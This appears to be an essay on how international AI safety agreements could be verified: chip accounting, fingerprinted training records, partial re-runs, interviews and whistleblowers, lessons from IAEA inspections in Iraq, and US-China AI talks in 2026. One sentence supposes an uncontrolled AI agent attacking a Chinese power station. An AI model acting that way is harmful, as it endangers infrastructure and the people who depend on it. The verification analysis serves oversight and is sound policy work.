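The trade bans would also be hardest to use against the two countries that matter most. If the US lost its certificate, Norway would have to ban any hospital software built on an American model, along with many other products. Norway might do that to a small country, but it would probably look for a way to excuse the US. Trager and colleagues admit that if a few key markets left, others could follow, weakening or ending the stricter version. They suggest giving the states with the most advanced AI more say in running the organisation, as the IAEA does for nuclear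 states. That might keep those states in, but it would also let them go easy on themselves.

Nobody had set up such an organisation by December 2026, but other proposals have followed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several and recommends a treaty that would require audits of training runs above a certain size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft agreement that would support a halt.

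### What a foreign assessor could check

All of these agreements need a way to check what a government reports. For example, Chinese assessors may want to know whether an American developer trained a model as agreed, but the US will not let them see the weights or code.

Inspectors could start with the data centres that the US has declared. They can count the chips in a building, read its electricity meters and compare the totals with chipmakers' sales. Trager and colleagues recommend a registry of who owns which chips, with a unique number for each. These measures require permission but no new technology. They show how much computing the developer could have done, but not how careful it was.

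According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, AI chips already have security features that could report their location and use after an update to their firmware, the built-in software that runs them. The draft agreement gives these reports only a supporting role because of their limitations. One obvious problem is that whoever controls a chip has ample opportunity to tamper with it.

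Records become much more informative if somebody can test them. In a method that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips occasionally log a fingerprint of the model during training. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if any of the weights change, but does not reveal them. The developer keeps a full record of the training run. Later the assessor picks a part of the run, and a computer repeats that part from one saved copy of the model to the next. If the resulting model's fingerprint does not match the logged one, the record is false. The computer could be a sealed machine on the developer's premises that both governments have inspected and that reports only whether the fingerprints match.

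Re-running parts of a model's training could show that the developer followed a process. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using such partial re-runs to confirm that a developer trained a model to follow an agreed specification, for instance one forbidding it to help anyone violate a treaty. Suppose, for illustration, that a training run has 1,000 stretches and the developer secretly used different rewards in 20 of them. Repeating 100 stretches at random would catch at least one of the 20 about 88% of the time, but it would use a tenth as much computing as the original run, which is a lot for a frontier model. Large training runs also do not always repeat exactly, so the assessor has to tolerate small differences, and a developer might disguise cheating as one of them.

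The same paper proposes having an AI system read the sensitive material and report only a verdict. This could cover test results, safety reviews and much else that a re-run would miss. But the two governments would have to agree on which AI to trust, and neither is likely to accept one built by the other.

It may be easier to ask people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes interviews with staff, limited to questions agreed beforehand so that nobody gives away trade secrets. An inspector could ask an engineer whether the team paused when a warning sign appeared, without asking how the model works. Whistleblowers can also report things that nobody thought to ask about. According to the paper, they could do this without a formal programme, but it would then be harder to arrange help and encouragement for them, such as regular contact in person.

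| Check | What the assessor could learn | Readiness | Evidence about the process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting declared data centres | How many chips there are and how much power they use | Possible now, with permission | No |
| Chip-based records | Where chips are and roughly how people used them | Partly built, but too easy to tamper with to rely on alone | Little, unless combined with re-runs |
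| Partial re-runs of training | Whether the training record is true | Not yet routine at frontier scale | Yes |
| AI-run checks | A verdict on confidential records | One to four years from mid-2025 | Yes |
| Interviews | Whether staff followed the agreed steps | Under a year to set up | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | Broken rules and hidden sites | Under a year to set up | Yes |

The estimates in years are from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and the rest are rougher judgments. They describe how soon a check could work if governments want it to. An engineer whose family lives under a hostile government may stay silent no matter how good the reporting channel is. The paper therefore proposes asylum for whistleblowers and channels that can withstand intense state surveillance.

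The cheapest and most readily available ways to learn about the development process rely on what people say. These methods become less informative as AI takes over more of the work, because people can describe only what they noticed.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

All the technical checks are also limited to sites the inspectors know about, as nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq.

Iraq ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted IAEA inspections. Inspectors regularly visited the declared buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and measured the reactor fuel there. They checked it again in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and found none missing. After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and in 1991 they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, including work done in buildings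 at Tuwaitha that they had not been visiting.

The earlier reports were accurate about the fuel Iraq had declared. But other governments wanted to know whether Iraq was building a bomb, and they could not learn that from knowing that none of the declared fuel was missing.

In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol to help close the gap. A state that accepts it has to declare much more, including some research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for the microscopic uranium particles that enrichment leaves behind. In 2003, wipes from a workshop in Tehran revealed enriched uranium even though Iran had renovated the building. The IAEA also studies satellite images and information from other governments. These measures work much better than counting declared fuel, but a state can decline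 the protocol, and one that has accepted it can stop cooperating.

Nuclear inspectors can look for traces of uranium dust, but AI inspectors have no equivalent. A large data centre uses a lot of power and gives off heat that satellites can detect, but once the chips have been removed, the empty building does not show what was trained there. Finding undeclared sites would depend more on whistleblowers and spies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that a data centre involves many people besides researchers, such as cooling technicians, and any of them might disclose it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would leave spying to national agencies, because they already do it and an international agency allowed to spy would be a new threat to everyone.

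Accounting for chips can still limit how much a hidden programme achieves. Suppose a state owns five million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 98% of them. If each of the missing 100,000 does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, together they could reach 10^26 calculations, the threshold in California's SB 53, in about a month. But a run ten times larger would take them nearly ten months, while the declared chips together could do it in six days. A government would have less to fear from a rival's secret programme if it knew the programme was this small, although a better training method could make small programmes more dangerous.

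### Where talks stood in December 2026

The US and China have discussed AI, but not yet inspections. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that they agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start a new round of AI safety talks. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The discussion did not cover American restrictions on selling chips to China, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China's commerce ministry described these talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

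On 26 September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, although President Xi's visit to Washington that week ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, called it a dialogue on AI (*Urgent*, 2026), while the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

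Other countries asked for more. On 21 September the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, together with the president of the European Commission, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). By the next day the number of countries had risen to 21, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The statement calls for:

- mandatory testing before companies deploy a model, and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks;
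- common standards among governments, and shared reporting of serious incidents;
- UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when AI passes certain levels of capability.

The last request comes closest to what Trager and colleagues had in mind, but the word "explore" creates no commitment. Neither the US nor China was among the signatories listed on 21 September, so the signatories were mostly asking for checks on models that other countries build. In November, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) said that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone.

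Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent planned for the US and China to share testing methods and set up a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods is a modest but useful step towards certification, because two governments cannot compare results from tests they don't both understand.

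In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This is a promise about process in the area where outsiders can see least, and his account mentions no way to check it. Even an honest inspector would have trouble deciding what counts as involvement. An officer who approves a hundred AI-selected targets after glancing at each is involved in much the same way as an engineer who approves AI-written code without reading it.

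### The case against, and the reply

Sceptics can point to almost everything else that happened that month. Three days before the summit, the US further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent abroad. The chip dispute remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). Bessent said that America's technological lead was its best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that believes this has little reason to accept a certificate that might require it to slow down.

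The chip restrictions also weaken the tools that certification would need. Trager and colleagues wanted to reward states that meet the standards with access to chips. Bessent says China has ordered few of the American chips it can still buy because it is trying to build its own, though he thinks it is many years behind. The more China succeeds, the less that reward is worth, and the less anyone could learn from records kept by American chips. China may also doubt that a certificate would restore its access once the US restricts chips for reasons unrelated to safety.

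The strongest sceptical argument is that certification might not cover secret state projects. Trager and colleagues exclude AI built under direct state authority for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could take a project out of the scheme by moving it to the defence ministry. They exclude it because private companies do most frontier development, military agreements take longer, and the civilian scheme could be a place to test methods for later use. These reasons are sensible, but a country's certificate could be entirely accurate while its most dangerous system was outside the scheme.

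Supporters of talks reply that governments can share an interest without trusting each other. Trager and colleagues think the permanent members of the Security Council all want to prevent global catastrophes and to stop smaller groups from threatening them with AI. In Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026), experts see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management. Former American officials told Chow that Washington could also use the talks to learn about China's progress and weaknesses. That may persuade some sceptics in Washington, but it is unlikely to reassure people in Beijing who already think that assessors are spies.

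This reply is convincing for incident reports, which help both sides even if each suspects the other of racing. If an uncontrolled AI agent attacks a Chinese power station from American computers, both governments will want to establish quickly that it was not an act of war. The reply is less convincing for certification. Two governments that won't slow down because they distrust each other might both do so if each could verify that the other had slowed down, but not if either expects to gain by going ahead alone. Bessent's remarks about keeping the lead suggest that the US may expect this, in which case better inspection would not persuade it to slow down.

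The American and Chinese governments could try out inspections on something neither much minds showing the other. Each might let the other's inspectors count the chips in one civilian data centre, without limiting how the owner uses them. The inspectors would learn what they needed to see and what their hosts refused to show, and neither country would have to delay a model. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
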